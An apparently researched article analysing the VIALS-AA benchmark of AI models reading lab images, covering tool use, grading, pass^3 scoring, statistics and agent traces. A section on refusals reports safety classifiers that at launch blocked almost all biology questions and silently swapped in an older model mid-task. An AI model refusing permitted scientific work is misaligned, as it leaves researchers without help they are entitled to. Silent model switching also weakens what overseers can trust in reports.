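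None of these four experiments involved an agent choosing its own crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models that do. They ran each model without tools, with tools, and with tools that returned a crop from a random place instead of the one requested. These are the results on V*:

| Model | Direct | With tools | Tools return random crops |
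|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

Thyme gained three points from tools and kept two of them when the crops were useless, so most of its small gain did not come from additional visual information. DeepEyes gained nothing from its tools in either condition. The bottom three models clearly used the crops' content, but their collapse in accuracy overstates how much. They often identified the crop as wrong, requested another and ran out of calls, which happened in 85% of Mini-o3's attempts. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below the normal tool run.

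Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, found even less benefit from tools in two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Of the problems the agents solved with tools, 96% for Thyme and 93% for DeepEyesV2 could also be solved without them, either by the same agent with its tools switched off or by a similar model trained without tools. In one example, an agent wrote code that only reloaded the original picture, while a model without tools answered the same question correctly on its first attempt.

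Applying that conclusion to VIALS would be a mistake. At least 40% of Claude Opus 5's correct tool-assisted answers were on questions it had never got right at sight, compared with 4–7% for the agents in Guo and colleagues' study. Those agents are small open models, tested on benchmarks where they already do well without tools. The models Lau and colleagues tested are much better at programming and scored about 25% without tools. There is little evidence on models of that class. *AgentVista* (2026) removed tools from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that both did best with the full set, but the set included web search, so the result does not isolate the value of inspecting the image more closely.

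These experiments make it likely that better views account for a good part of the August gains, especially on tasks that involve finding or counting something small. They don't justify attributing all 43 points to perception. They also show that two agents can make similar-looking crops while only one depends on what the crops contain, so this explanation needs to be checked for each model.

### Which set-up is the better test

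Lau and colleagues prefer direct answering for two reasons. Scientists can read these images fairly quickly just by looking, so a competent scientific AI should be able to as well. Laboratories also now produce enormous numbers of images. In Cell Painting, for example, researchers stain several parts of the cell and photograph the effects of hundreds of thousands of chemical and genetic changes. A model that needs many times as much computation per image will speed up such work less.

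The first reason depends on what counts as just looking. A person's gaze moves around a picture, and someone unsure of a faint band leans in or enlarges it. Ma and colleagues point out that people routinely zoom in and re-check details, while most models work from a single encoding of the image. Direct answering is therefore a stricter condition than the one scientists work under. Scientists also use software to set gates or measure bands, and the VIALS question about Nrf2 is hard to answer without it.

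The point about volume is stronger, though Cell Painting is an odd example, because researchers already measure those images with automated software. The point applies better to a service that has to interpret thousands of varied blots or plots a day.

Artificial Analysis lists tool use as a difference from Handshake AI's one-shot test but does not argue for it in the methodology. There are still good reasons to allow tools. A laboratory that wants a correct answer has no reason to forbid the model from enlarging the picture, and coding agents that can do so are already in ordinary use. Tools also separate the models better, since the six that scored within six points of each other at sight differed greatly in what they could do with a sandbox.

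Direct answering is still the better test of whether a new model sees better. A tool-assisted score can also rise because the model writes better code or checks its work more carefully, and VIALS-AA does not include a direct run for comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% is therefore good evidence of what an agent built on that model can do with these images, but it does not show whether the model can read a gel at sight any better than its predecessors could in August.

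## Grading the answers and scoring three repeats

The judge marks each of a model's 483 answers right or wrong. Artificial Analysis counts a task toward the model's score only if all three answers to it are right. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solve about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but under this rule they score 45% and 63%.

### How the judge decides

The model ends its response with a line that starts "ANSWER:", and software passes only the text after that marker to the judge. In Handshake AI's test, a response without the marker counts as empty, and therefore wrong, even if the right answer appears in the reasoning.

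The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but normally not the image. Lau and colleagues instruct it to compare the two answers rather than solve the problem itself. A judge that worked out its own answer could make the same mistakes as the models it grades.

The judge accepts a synonym if it is equally specific, a list in a different order if order doesn't matter, a number in scientific notation, and a missing unit if the question makes the unit obvious. It rejects a list with an item missing or added, and a term that is broader or narrower than the question requires. For example, it rejected one model's answer to the *Salmonella* and *Yersinia* question, "Enterobacteriaceae", as too narrow because that is a family within the order Enterobacterales.

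Numerical answers must match the reference exactly, unless the experts set an acceptable range for the task, in which case any number inside that range passes. If the reference is six cells, an answer of five or seven is wrong. The judge may not add its own tolerance, and if the question specifies a number of decimal places, the answer must be right to the last one.

This strictness suits counts better than measurements. A count of cells has one exact answer, but two careful people reading a percentage off a plot may differ in the last digit. The experts therefore need to set a range wherever one is reasonable, because the judge cannot add one later. The grading also ignores the size of an error, so a model that counts 49 colonies instead of 50 gets the same mark as one that counts 5.

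The judge ignores the reasoning, so a model can pass by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. Requiring three correct answers gives some protection against luck. A model that guesses among three equally likely options has a 1 in 3 chance of being right on a single attempt, but only a 1 in 27 chance of being right on all three.

Sometimes the judge cannot tell from the text alone whether the model's answer matches the reference. For example, the reference may name a sample while the model gives the number of the lane that holds it. The judge is then called again with the image attached, which it may use only to match the labels. In Handshake AI's main test, well under 1% of the judge's calls needed the image.

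### How far the judge can be trusted

Lau and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, as the judge because comparing two short answers is easy. Human experts independently graded 4,685 responses covering all 161 tasks, and the judge's grades matched theirs on 99.9% of the responses, or all but three to seven.

The best models in the August test were right about a quarter of the time without tools, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the experts on roughly three-quarters of such answers or more. The actual agreement of 99.9% is far higher, which shows that the judge applies the reference answers as a person would. The comparison doesn't test whether the reference answers are right, because the human graders worked from the same ones.

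VIALS-AA uses a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at medium effort. Artificial Analysis still makes a text-only call first and a call with images only when needed. The 99.9% result is for GPT-5-mini, so it may not hold for GPT-6 Luna, although a newer model is unlikely to be worse at such a simple job.

Small grading errors matter more under the all-three rule, because a model loses the whole task if one correct answer is wrongly rejected. If the judge wrongly rejected 0.1% of correct answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about a third of a task on average. At 1%, it would lose about three tasks, more than its lead over GPT-6 Astra. Checking GPT-6 Luna against human graders would therefore be useful, even if it only confirmed the earlier figure.

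GPT-6 Luna is also tested in VIALS-AA, at a higher effort setting, and four of the leading models come from the same developer. A judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Lau and colleagues checked for this bias when testing several judges and found little evidence of it. There is also little room for bias when an answer, such as "40–50 kDa", matches the reference exactly.

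### Refusals and missing answers

When a model refused a question, returned nothing or failed because of a technical fault, Lau and colleagues retried the request three more times and then counted it as wrong. In the August results, 13 of the 483 responses from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 failed after all retries, as did six of Kimi K3's 483, two of Grok 4.6's and one of Mistral Medium 3.5's. The other six models had no such failures. The judge also has to reject replies such as "cannot determine".

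The same refusals would lower a score more under the VIALS-AA rule, which requires all three repeats to be correct. Muse Spark's 13 missing responses lowered its mean accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Under the VIALS-AA rule, they would have lowered its score by eight points if each had fallen on a different task that the model otherwise got right.

Artificial Analysis has no separate rule for refusals in VIALS-AA. Its general practice is to retry a technical failure up to 30 times and then have a person review the question. It does not publish results compromised by persistent failures. A proprietary model's score may fall if every available service for it blocks a question, but the company considers that effect immaterial across its tests.

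Anthropic runs *classifiers*, small AI systems that screen requests, in front of Claude Fable 5 to stop people from using it to make biological weapons, among other things. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Lau and colleagues therefore left the model out of their August results. Counting the blocked requests as wrong would have given one of the strongest models of the summer a score close to zero, which would have reflected Anthropic's filter rather than the model's ability to read a gel.

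How a test handles refusals can greatly change a model's score. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures dropped it from second place to 94th.

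Anthropic has since loosened the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports about 85% fewer biology-related interventions across Anthropic's products. Lau and colleagues may have run their test before that change. The change mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions, and a classifier may still be more likely to flag a plasmid map or a drug-binding view than a question about symptoms.

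### What "with fallback" means

Two of the leading entries in VIALS-AA are Claude Opus 5.5 (max, with fallback) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max, with fallback). A *fallback* happens when a classifier flags a request and an older or less capable model answers instead.

Claude Opus 5 substitutes for Opus 5.5 on biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the switch happens for dual-use requests, which could serve research or harm, in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers get a refusal unless they set it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 confirms that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. The help page does not cover Sonnet 5.5, but the label implies a similar arrangement.

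So the 61% for Opus 5.5 reflects the work of two models, because Opus 5 did whatever work the classifiers diverted. The switch can happen mid-task, since Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files. An agent could start on a gel, open a labelled crop and trigger the filter. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators saw an older model take over from Fable 5 partway through, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch.

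It is unclear how much work was diverted in VIALS-AA. The closest evidence is from June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with fallback on its Intelligence Index and found that about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, triggered a switch. VIALS-AA consists entirely of life science, which suggests a higher share, but Anthropic has since rewritten the filter.

Opus 5, the substitute, was the most accurate model in Handshake AI's August runs with tools, so the switches probably lowered Opus 5.5's score by only a few points. The blended score is the relevant one for a laboratory with an ordinary account and fallback turned on. It is a poor guide for a laboratory that connects without fallback, because some of its requests will fail.

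### Three ways to score three attempts

After the judge grades the answers, each task has zero to three correct attempts. N is the number of tasks, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of tasks with exactly one, two and three correct attempts. The last column below uses an invented test of ten tasks, in which a model gets five tasks right all three times, one twice, one once and three never.

| Metric | Formula | Invented example |
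|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃) ÷ 3N | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
| pass@3 | (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) ÷ N | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| pass^3 | n₃ ÷ N | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |

*Mean accuracy* (pass@1), which Artificial Analysis calls "Average of 3", is the share of all attempts that are correct. It is the best estimate of how often a single attempt will be correct. *pass@3* credits a task if any of the three attempts succeeds, so it measures best-case performance over three attempts. *pass^3*, the VIALS-AA score, credits a task only if all three succeed. It can never be higher than mean accuracy, which can never be higher than pass@3.

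Artificial Analysis chose pass^3 because scientists cannot rely on a result that changes from one run to the next. Lau and colleagues also call consistency a basic requirement for trusting a model in critical research, though they use mean accuracy for their own headline score. The argument is sound, but most people run a model once, and mean accuracy is a more natural measure for them. Requiring every repeat to be correct also makes the score depend on how many repeats the tester chooses. A model that is right 90% of the time on every task would score 73% with three repeats and 59% with five.

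Repeating a question also tests only whether a model is consistent when the image and wording stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets a stricter test with 544 elementary prompts, some with images, in families of four closely related variants. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

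A model that reads one VIALS image correctly three times might still answer incorrectly if the same gel were cropped differently or the question were reworded. Consistency across such changes is closer to what a laboratory needs, because no two of its gels are identical.

### The ranking on 6 November 2026

The launch article by Artificial Analysis gives task counts for the first two models below. The other counts follow from the rounded percentages.

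| Model | Score (pass^3) | Tasks right three times, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 64% | 103 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max, with fallback) | 61% | 98 or 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max, with fallback) | 60% | 96 or 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 59% | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | 45% | 72 or 73 |

Artificial Analysis also tested other models, so these rows may not be consecutive places. The first five models are within eight tasks of one another, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 20 tasks below the fifth.

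These are launch-day scores, and newer models have come out since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and passed Gemini 4 Carbon, with only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher. The day after that article came out, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a slight improvement on Carbon. Any of these models might lead VIALS-AA, though the Index is a poor predictor of VIALS-AA rankings.

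### Reliable on some tasks, hopeless on others

A model could score 63% by being fairly good at every task, or by being excellent at some and unable to do others. The two published figures for GPT-6 Astra are enough to show which describes it.

If every task were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, the model would need a success rate of about 86% per attempt to get all three right on 63% of tasks (0.857³ is 0.63). It would then fail all three attempts on only 0.3% of tasks (0.143³), or fewer than one of the 161 tasks on average. Its pass@3 would be 99.7%.

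In fact, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 is about 75%. It failed all three attempts on roughly 40 tasks. The tasks are therefore very unequal for this model, and most fall at one extreme or the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro fails completely on about as many, but far more of its successes are unsteady:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right all three times | 63% (101 tasks) | 45% (72 or 73) |
| Right once or twice | about 12% (20) | about 30% (48) |
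| Never right | about 25% (40) | about 25% (40) |

The same figures also limit the possible range of mean accuracy. On an unstable task, the model gets one or two of the three attempts right, which earns one-third or two-thirds of the credit. GPT-6 Astra's mean accuracy must therefore be between about 67% (63 plus a third of 12) and 71% (63 plus two-thirds of 12). For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the range is 55% to 65%. These limits could shift by a point or so because "around three-quarters" is rounded.

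The gap between the two models is therefore smaller for someone who runs a model only once. It is 18 points on pass^3 but between 2 and 16 points on mean accuracy. GPT-6 Astra is still clearly better. On the tasks it solved at least once, 89–95% of its attempts were right, compared with 73–87% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's instability may come from its temperature setting, which can differ between models. The published scores do not separate that effect from differences in how well the models read images.

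Running the model again or choosing its most common answer will not help much with the roughly 40 tasks that each model never solves. Some of these tasks may have wrong reference answers. It would be useful to know whether the two models fail on the same 40. If they do, those tasks are either beyond current models or faulty, and an expert could recheck them in a few days.

Three attempts are also too few to show that a model is reliable on any single task. A model with a 37% chance of success on a task would still get it right all three times in about one case in 20. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is reliable comes from the whole set of tasks, where mixed results are rare.

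### Why 65.8% in August and 64% in November do not compare

The best result with tools in August was a mean accuracy of 65.8%, by Claude Opus 5. The best in November was a pass^3 score of 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. These are different metrics, so the lower November figure doesn't show that models got worse at reading laboratory images.

Mean accuracy alone is a poor guide to pass^3. A model with a mean accuracy of 65.8% could have a pass^3 of almost 66% if it got about two-thirds of the tasks right every time, or zero if it got nearly every task right exactly twice out of three. Gemini 4 Carbon got 103 tasks right all three times, so its mean accuracy is at least 64%. It would be 88% if the model had been right twice on each of the other 58.

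Realistic values are well within those limits. If Claude Opus 5 was unstable on 12% to 30% of tasks, the range set by GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, its pass^3 in August was between 46% and 62%. If Gemini 4 Carbon was as stable as GPT-6 Astra, its mean accuracy in November was between 68% and 72%. On either measure, the November leader probably scored higher than the August leader, by 2 to 18 points.

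The choice of metric can make a large difference to the score for the same runs. In the direct-answering results from August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had a mean accuracy of 26.5%, but Lau and colleagues report a pass^3 below 17% for both.

Even with the same metric, the August and November results would not be directly comparable, because the harness and the judge both changed. The harness alone can shift a score considerably. Artificial Analysis could settle the comparison by running Claude Opus 5 in Stirrup.

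### How much of the ranking is chance

Chance affects a VIALS-AA score in two ways. The model may do better or worse when it runs again, and the 161 tasks are only a sample of the questions someone could ask about laboratory images.

The second source is larger. If the tasks were a random sample, the standard error of a score p would be √(p(1 − p)/N). For Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 64%, that is √(0.64 × 0.36/161), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 57% to 71%. The scores of the first five models in the table all fall inside that interval.

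More repeats would not reduce the margin of error much, because they would use the same tasks. Halving it would take four times as many tasks (644), and reducing it to two points would take about 2,200. For a single domain of 23 tasks, the margin at the same score is about 20 points either way.

The formula is only approximate here because experts wrote the tasks to fill quotas for each domain rather than drawing them at random from laboratory work. The interval also covers only chance variation, not faults such as wrong reference answers or an unrepresentative choice of images.

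The error bars that Lau and colleagues report for their results show how much accuracy might change if someone ran the same 161 tasks again. They calculated the bars by resampling the three attempts at each task while keeping the set of tasks fixed, so the bars do not show how a model would do on new tasks. Readers who assume they do will think the scores are more precise than they are.

Even if only these 161 tasks matter, Gemini 4 Carbon's two-task lead is within the range of re-run noise. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's instability comes from 27 tasks on which it has an even chance at each attempt. About 20 of them would then show mixed results, as observed, and three or four would come out right all three times by luck. The number of these lucky tasks would typically vary by 1.7 between one full run and the next. If Gemini 4 Carbon is equally unstable, the gap between the two models would typically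 vary by about 2.4 tasks, which is more than the lead.

### The paired comparison that would test a lead

Comparing two models' separate confidence intervals is too cautious, because both models answered the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain many hard gels, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the tasks on which the two models' results differ.

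The remaining tasks are those that only one of the two models got right all three times. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Gemini 4 Carbon's two-task lead over the second-place model is not evidence of a real difference, and this is clear without seeing the individual results. The lead would be most convincing if the models differed on exactly two tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon won both. But if each model were equally likely to win each of those tasks, one of them would win both half the time. If the models instead differed on 22 tasks and split them 12 to 10, the evidence would be weaker still, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 83% of the time.

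Gemini 4 Carbon's eight-task lead over GPT-6.1 Sol could be meaningful, depending on how many tasks only one of the two models got right. By the usual standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm, the lead would be statistically significant only if there were no more than 12 such tasks, split 10 to 2, for example. If there were 20, one model would have to win at least 15 of them, a lead of ten tasks or about six points.

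Anyone with the task-by-task marks could run this test in a few minutes. A more detailed version would compare the number of correct attempts on each task, from zero to three, instead of a single pass or fail. It would use more of the data, but would test for a difference in mean accuracy rather than in the headline score.

The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough to pass even without those marks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads by at least 30 tasks. In the worst case, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved all 58 tasks that Gemini 4 Carbon missed, and Gemini 4 Carbon alone solved 88 or 89. Fair coin flips would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

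## How models inspect an image, step by step

Two models with almost the same score can do very different amounts of work. Traces show that work turn by turn, and Artificial Analysis introduces them with the question about protein spot 22. The model has to find the spot in a small image, 412 by 409 pixels, and use the vertical axis to identify its weight range. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the reference answer, 40–50 kDa. Grok 4.7 took the most turns of the three and answered 50–70 kDa.

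### Three runs on the same gel

GPT-6 Astra listed the files, checked the image's dimensions and opened the original. It then made a copy four times as wide and four times as high, and opened that. It wrote "40-50 kDa" to the answer file in turn 5, and the run ended in turn 6. It did not draw reference lines, measure pixels or adjust the contrast.

The model may still have reasoned at length during this short run, because it was on its "max" effort setting and models can reason between actions without calling a tool.

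Claude Sonnet 5.5, also on max, took 18 turns. It opened a copy of the gel at three times the size, then cropped an area of about 220 by 160 pixels around the spot and enlarged it sixfold. It measured the ladder bands, examined the pixels near the arrow that leads from the printed number to the spot, and drew reference lines. It also raised the contrast. The name of the resulting file, clahe22, suggests that it used a common method that adjusts contrast separately in each small tile of a picture. This makes a faint spot easier to see against a pale background, but also makes noise more visible. The model converted pixel positions into weights in turn 16 and submitted its answer in turn 17.

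On its "xhigh" setting, Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times. It laid a coordinate grid over the region, drew guide lines at known weights and labelled individual pixels. It also applied thresholds, which turn each pixel black or white depending on whether it is darker than a chosen level.

### From a pixel row to a weight

Sonnet 5.5's code printed its results for four features. Image software numbers pixel rows from the top, so rows with higher numbers are lower on the gel, where the lighter proteins are.

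| Feature | Pixel row | Weight, log-linear | Weight, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 kDa | 52.7 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa | 49.7 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa | 48.6 kDa |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa | 48.0 kDa |

Log-linear interpolation assumes that the logarithm of the weight changes at a steady rate between two neighbouring ladder bands. If bands of weight W₁ and W₂ lie at rows y₁ and y₂, the weight W at a row y between them is given by:

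log W = log W₁ + (y − y₁) ÷ (y₂ − y₁) × (log W₂ − log W₁)

A row 30% of the way from one band to the next therefore has a logarithm 30% of the way between theirs.

The last column uses PCHIP, which draws a smooth curve through the ladder points instead of joining them with straight segments. The two methods differ by at most 0.3 kDa here. The choice of feature matters far more, because the printed number and the spot are 4.3 kDa apart.

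The same formula shows how close the spot is to the 50 kDa line. The base-10 logarithms of 53.0, 50 and 49.7 are 1.7243, 1.6990 and 1.6964. From the printed number (53.0 kDa) down to the arrow tip (49.7 kDa), the logarithm falls by 0.0279 over 9.5 rows. The 50 kDa line is where it has fallen by 0.0253, which is 91% of the way, or 8.6 rows down. That puts the line at about row 167.6, 4.4 rows above the centre of the spot at row 172.

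That gap is about 1% of the picture's height. It grows to about 18 pixels on GPT-6 Astra's enlargement and 26 on Sonnet 5.5's close crop, which makes it much easier to see.

The measurements are less precise than their decimal places imply, because the picture is a JPEG, a format that compresses blocks of eight by eight pixels and can smear faint detail within a block. Small errors would not change the result, though. One row of pixels corresponds to about 0.3 kDa at this height, and the 50 kDa line would have to be more than four rows out of place to put the spot's centre in the higher range.

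Sonnet 5.5 also calculated more than the question required. To choose between 40–50 and 50–70 kDa, a reader only needs to see whether the spot is above or below the 50 kDa mark. Interpolation also shows how far the spot's weight is from 50 kDa. GPT-6 Astra could therefore manage with one good look, but the same approach would be riskier if the question required a weight to the nearest kilodalton.

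### A careful measurement of the wrong thing

In its last annotated picture, Grok 4.7 circled the printed "22" in orange and the arrow tip in red, with the tip on a green guide line for 50 kDa. It chose 50–70 kDa as its final answer, citing the label and the line leading from it. Artificial Analysis concludes that the model probably took the range from the annotation instead of the faint spot.

Sonnet 5.5's measurements support that conclusion. They put the printed number at 53.0 kDa and the arrow tip less than one pixel row below the 50 kDa line, so a reader who measures between those two features would get a range that starts at 50 and goes up. Grok 4.7 put the tip on the 50 kDa line, which is nearly the same position, so its scale was about right and its error was in what it measured.

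Grids and guide lines cannot correct such a mistake, because they locate a feature without showing whether it is the right one. Thresholding may even have made things worse, because a threshold that separates black from pale keeps the printed number and the arrow but can erase a faint spot.

Looking for a smudge just beyond the arrow tip and measuring that would have been a more useful check. Sonnet 5.5 did something close to this when it listed the weights it calculated for the label, the arrow and the spot. The list shows that the answer depends on which feature is measured.

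### The other four published tasks

The article's other examples are "Validate the FMO controls", "Read a plasmid digest", "Count hydrophobic contacts" and "Find the shared ancestor". They require different kinds of inspection, and a sandbox helps more with some parts of them than with others.

**FMO controls.** To check a gate against an FMO control, the reader compares the gate's edge with the top of the background signal. An agent can crop one panel at a time and convert a pixel position into a signal value. If the axis is logarithmic, the calculation is the same as on the gel, so an edge halfway between the marks for 1,000 and 10,000 is at about 3,200, rather than the 5,500 it would be on a linear scale. But many flow cytometry plots switch to a linear scale near zero, where the logarithmic formula would give a wrong value. The agent must also use the labels and its knowledge of the method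 to work out which dye each sample lacks.

**A plasmid digest** suits code well once the agent has the cutting positions. For example, if an enzyme cuts a hypothetical 6,000-base-pair ring at positions 500, 2,100 and 4,700, subtracting neighbouring positions gives fragments of 1,600 and 2,600 base pairs. The third fragment runs from 4,700 through the zero point to 500, a length of 1,800. The three lengths add up to 6,000, the size of the ring.

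The agent can use that total to catch a mistake in subtraction, but not a misread label. If it misreads 2,100 as 2,700, the fragments become 2,200, 2,000 and 1,800, which still add up to 6,000. Missing a cut also leaves the total unchanged, because it merges two fragments. To catch a misread label, the agent has to enlarge the map and read each position again.

Binding diagrams pack small symbols and labels close together, so enlargement should help. One VIALS question that Lau and colleagues quote asks for the ratio of residues that form hydrophobic contacts in one loop of a protein to residues that form electrostatic contacts in another. The answer is 2:0. Confirming the zero is laborious because the agent has to check every residue in the second loop for electrostatic contacts. A crop of one part of the diagram cannot rule out a contact somewhere else, and enlargement does not explain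 what a symbol stands for.

The question about the shared ancestor of *Salmonella enterica* and *Yersinia pestis* is a task of this type. Enlarging the tree makes the names legible, but a tight crop around the two names cuts off the lines that join them, which are needed to find the ancestor. An agent could instead copy the tree into code as a list that gives the parent of every fork and tip. The program would climb from the first species to the root, recording each fork, then climb from the second species until it reached a fork it had already recorded.

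That program takes a few lines and introduces no errors. The difficult part is copying the tree correctly from the picture. If the agent attaches one species to the wrong fork, the code will return the wrong ancestor with no sign of the mistake.

### Whether more inspection helps

Models differ widely in how much they use tools, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores are almost the same, at 60% and 59%, a difference of one or two tasks. More intelligent models tend to make fewer tool calls.

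The comparison doesn't show that most of the inspection is wasted, partly because tool calls vary in how much work they do. One model may write a single script that crops the image, enlarges it, sharpens it and measures a band, while another makes a separate call for each step. Counting turns has the same problem, because one turn can include several tool calls. Stirrup also lets each model choose its own approach, so much of the variation may come from working style.

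The larger problem is that the comparison is between different models. Suppose two models have the following accuracy, in invented numbers, when they make fewer or more calls per task:

| | Fewer calls | More calls |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 60% with 5 calls | 68% with 10 calls |
| Weaker model | 30% with 15 calls | 50% with 30 calls |

Both models do better with more inspection. But if the stronger model normally makes 5 calls and the weaker one 30, a chart of their usual behaviour shows 60% accuracy at 5 calls and 50% at 30. Limiting the weaker model to 15 calls because of this chart would lower its accuracy by 20 points.

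Real models could easily produce the same pattern. A model that recognises the right feature in its first view has little need for more, while one that reads images less accurately may need the extra views to reach a similar score. If Sonnet 5.5 made as few calls as GPT-6.1 Sol, it might score well below that model or it might score the same, and the published totals fit either possibility.

Comparing a single model's traces can mislead in a similar way. An agent that looks once at a clear image and many times at a confusing one will have its longest traces on the hardest tasks, where it also makes the most mistakes, even if the extra looks don't cause them. Grok 4.7's 27 turns on spot 22 may likewise have resulted from its difficulty with the image rather than caused it.

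Testing whether extra inspection helps requires varying the amount of inspection for a single model. The August runs come close because they used two harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate when it used more tokens, but Claude Opus 5 was not. The harness changed along with the token use, so neither result isolates the effect of looking longer. Most models gained much more from having tools at all, but that gain doesn't show whether the twentieth view of an image helps more than the fifth.

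A direct test would run one model on all 161 tasks several times, with limits of, say, 3, 10 and 30 tool calls. If accuracy were no higher with 30 calls than with 10, the extra calls would not be helping that model. The limit would have to be stated in the prompt, because a model that expects many more calls may run out before it has written an answer.

A second experiment would have the model give a provisional answer after every turn without ending the run. For Grok 4.7 on spot 22, this would show whether the extra inspection was useless because the model had chosen 50–70 kDa from the start, or harmful because the model first had the right range and then abandoned it.

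### Reading an image without seeing it

Artificial Analysis also tested models without native vision, which have to work out what a picture contains through code alone.

Some laboratory images are well suited to analysis by a program. A program can find the ladder's bands on a gel by averaging the darkness of each pixel row within the ladder's lane, which makes the bands appear as peaks. It can count separate cells by applying a threshold and grouping touching dark or bright pixels. Text recognition returns printed words and their positions, which could supply many of the names and numbers on a plasmid map.

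The hard part is deciding what the shapes are. A program that groups touching pixels will count two touching cells as one and a speck of dust as a cell. A person would notice both mistakes at a glance, but a model without vision has to look for signs of them in the numbers, such as a "cell" twice the size of the others.

Spot 22 would be especially hard. Text recognition could find the printed "22", but its position corresponds to 53 kDa, which is in the wrong range. The model would have to recognize that the number is only a label, find the arrow among the dark pixels, and search beyond its tip for a patch only slightly darker than its surroundings. Grok 4.7 ended up at the label even though it had vision.

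Some of Artificial Analysis's other tests are easier for the same models. In GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, the company gives every model the text of all the pages, and models without image input get only the text. That text preserves much of a document's content. A gel has little text beyond its labels, and its evidence is in the position and darkness of its marks.

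When a model without vision answers a VIALS-AA question correctly, that is evidence that it can analyze images with code. This skill can be useful to a laboratory, since much scientific software works the same way, but it doesn't show how well a model sees. Two models with equal leaderboard scores may therefore have very different abilities, and one could fail badly on images that are hard to measure with simple methods, such as a three-dimensional view of a protein.

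### What a trace can prove

A trace is good evidence of what an agent did because another person can check each step. Anyone with the gel can look for a faint spot at row 172 and redo the calculation. Log-linear interpolation between the arrow tip at row 168.5 (49.7 kDa) and the spot's lower edge at row 174 (48.1 kDa) gives 48.7 kDa for row 172, which matches the value that Sonnet 5.5's code printed.

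GPT-6 Astra's run contains only two views of the gel and an answer, so a scientist who doubts the answer has to read the gel again from scratch. Sonnet 5.5 took three times as many turns to reach the same result, but its explicit measurements gave a reviewer a specific row to inspect, an advantage the score does not capture.

Traces can also make a mistake quick to spot. A biologist who opened Grok 4.7's final picture would see circles around the number and the arrow but none around the spot. The mistake isn't apparent from the answer alone, because 50–70 kDa is a plausible weight for a protein.

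Establishing why a model chose its answer is harder. A single trace isn't enough to tell whether GPT-6 Astra saw the faint spot just under the 50 kDa line or placed the spot roughly and was lucky.

Sonnet 5.5's longer record has a similar gap. The model interpolated in turn 16, ten turns after it first opened its close crop of the spot. It may have settled on 40–50 kDa at that first look and used the measurements only to confirm it, in which case the calculation still supports the answer but isn't how the model reached it.

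Grok 4.7's error also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have misinterpreted the gel's annotation and taken the printed number as the protein's position. Or it may have correctly looked for the spot, failed to detect the faint mark, and used the arrow as the nearest substitute. These problems would need different remedies.

Grok 4.7's explanation helps show how it read the image, because it cited the label and the line. But a model's explanation can leave out what actually led to its choice, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When Lau and colleagues asked models answering at sight to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, answers rated 4 or 5 were right at most 30% of the time.

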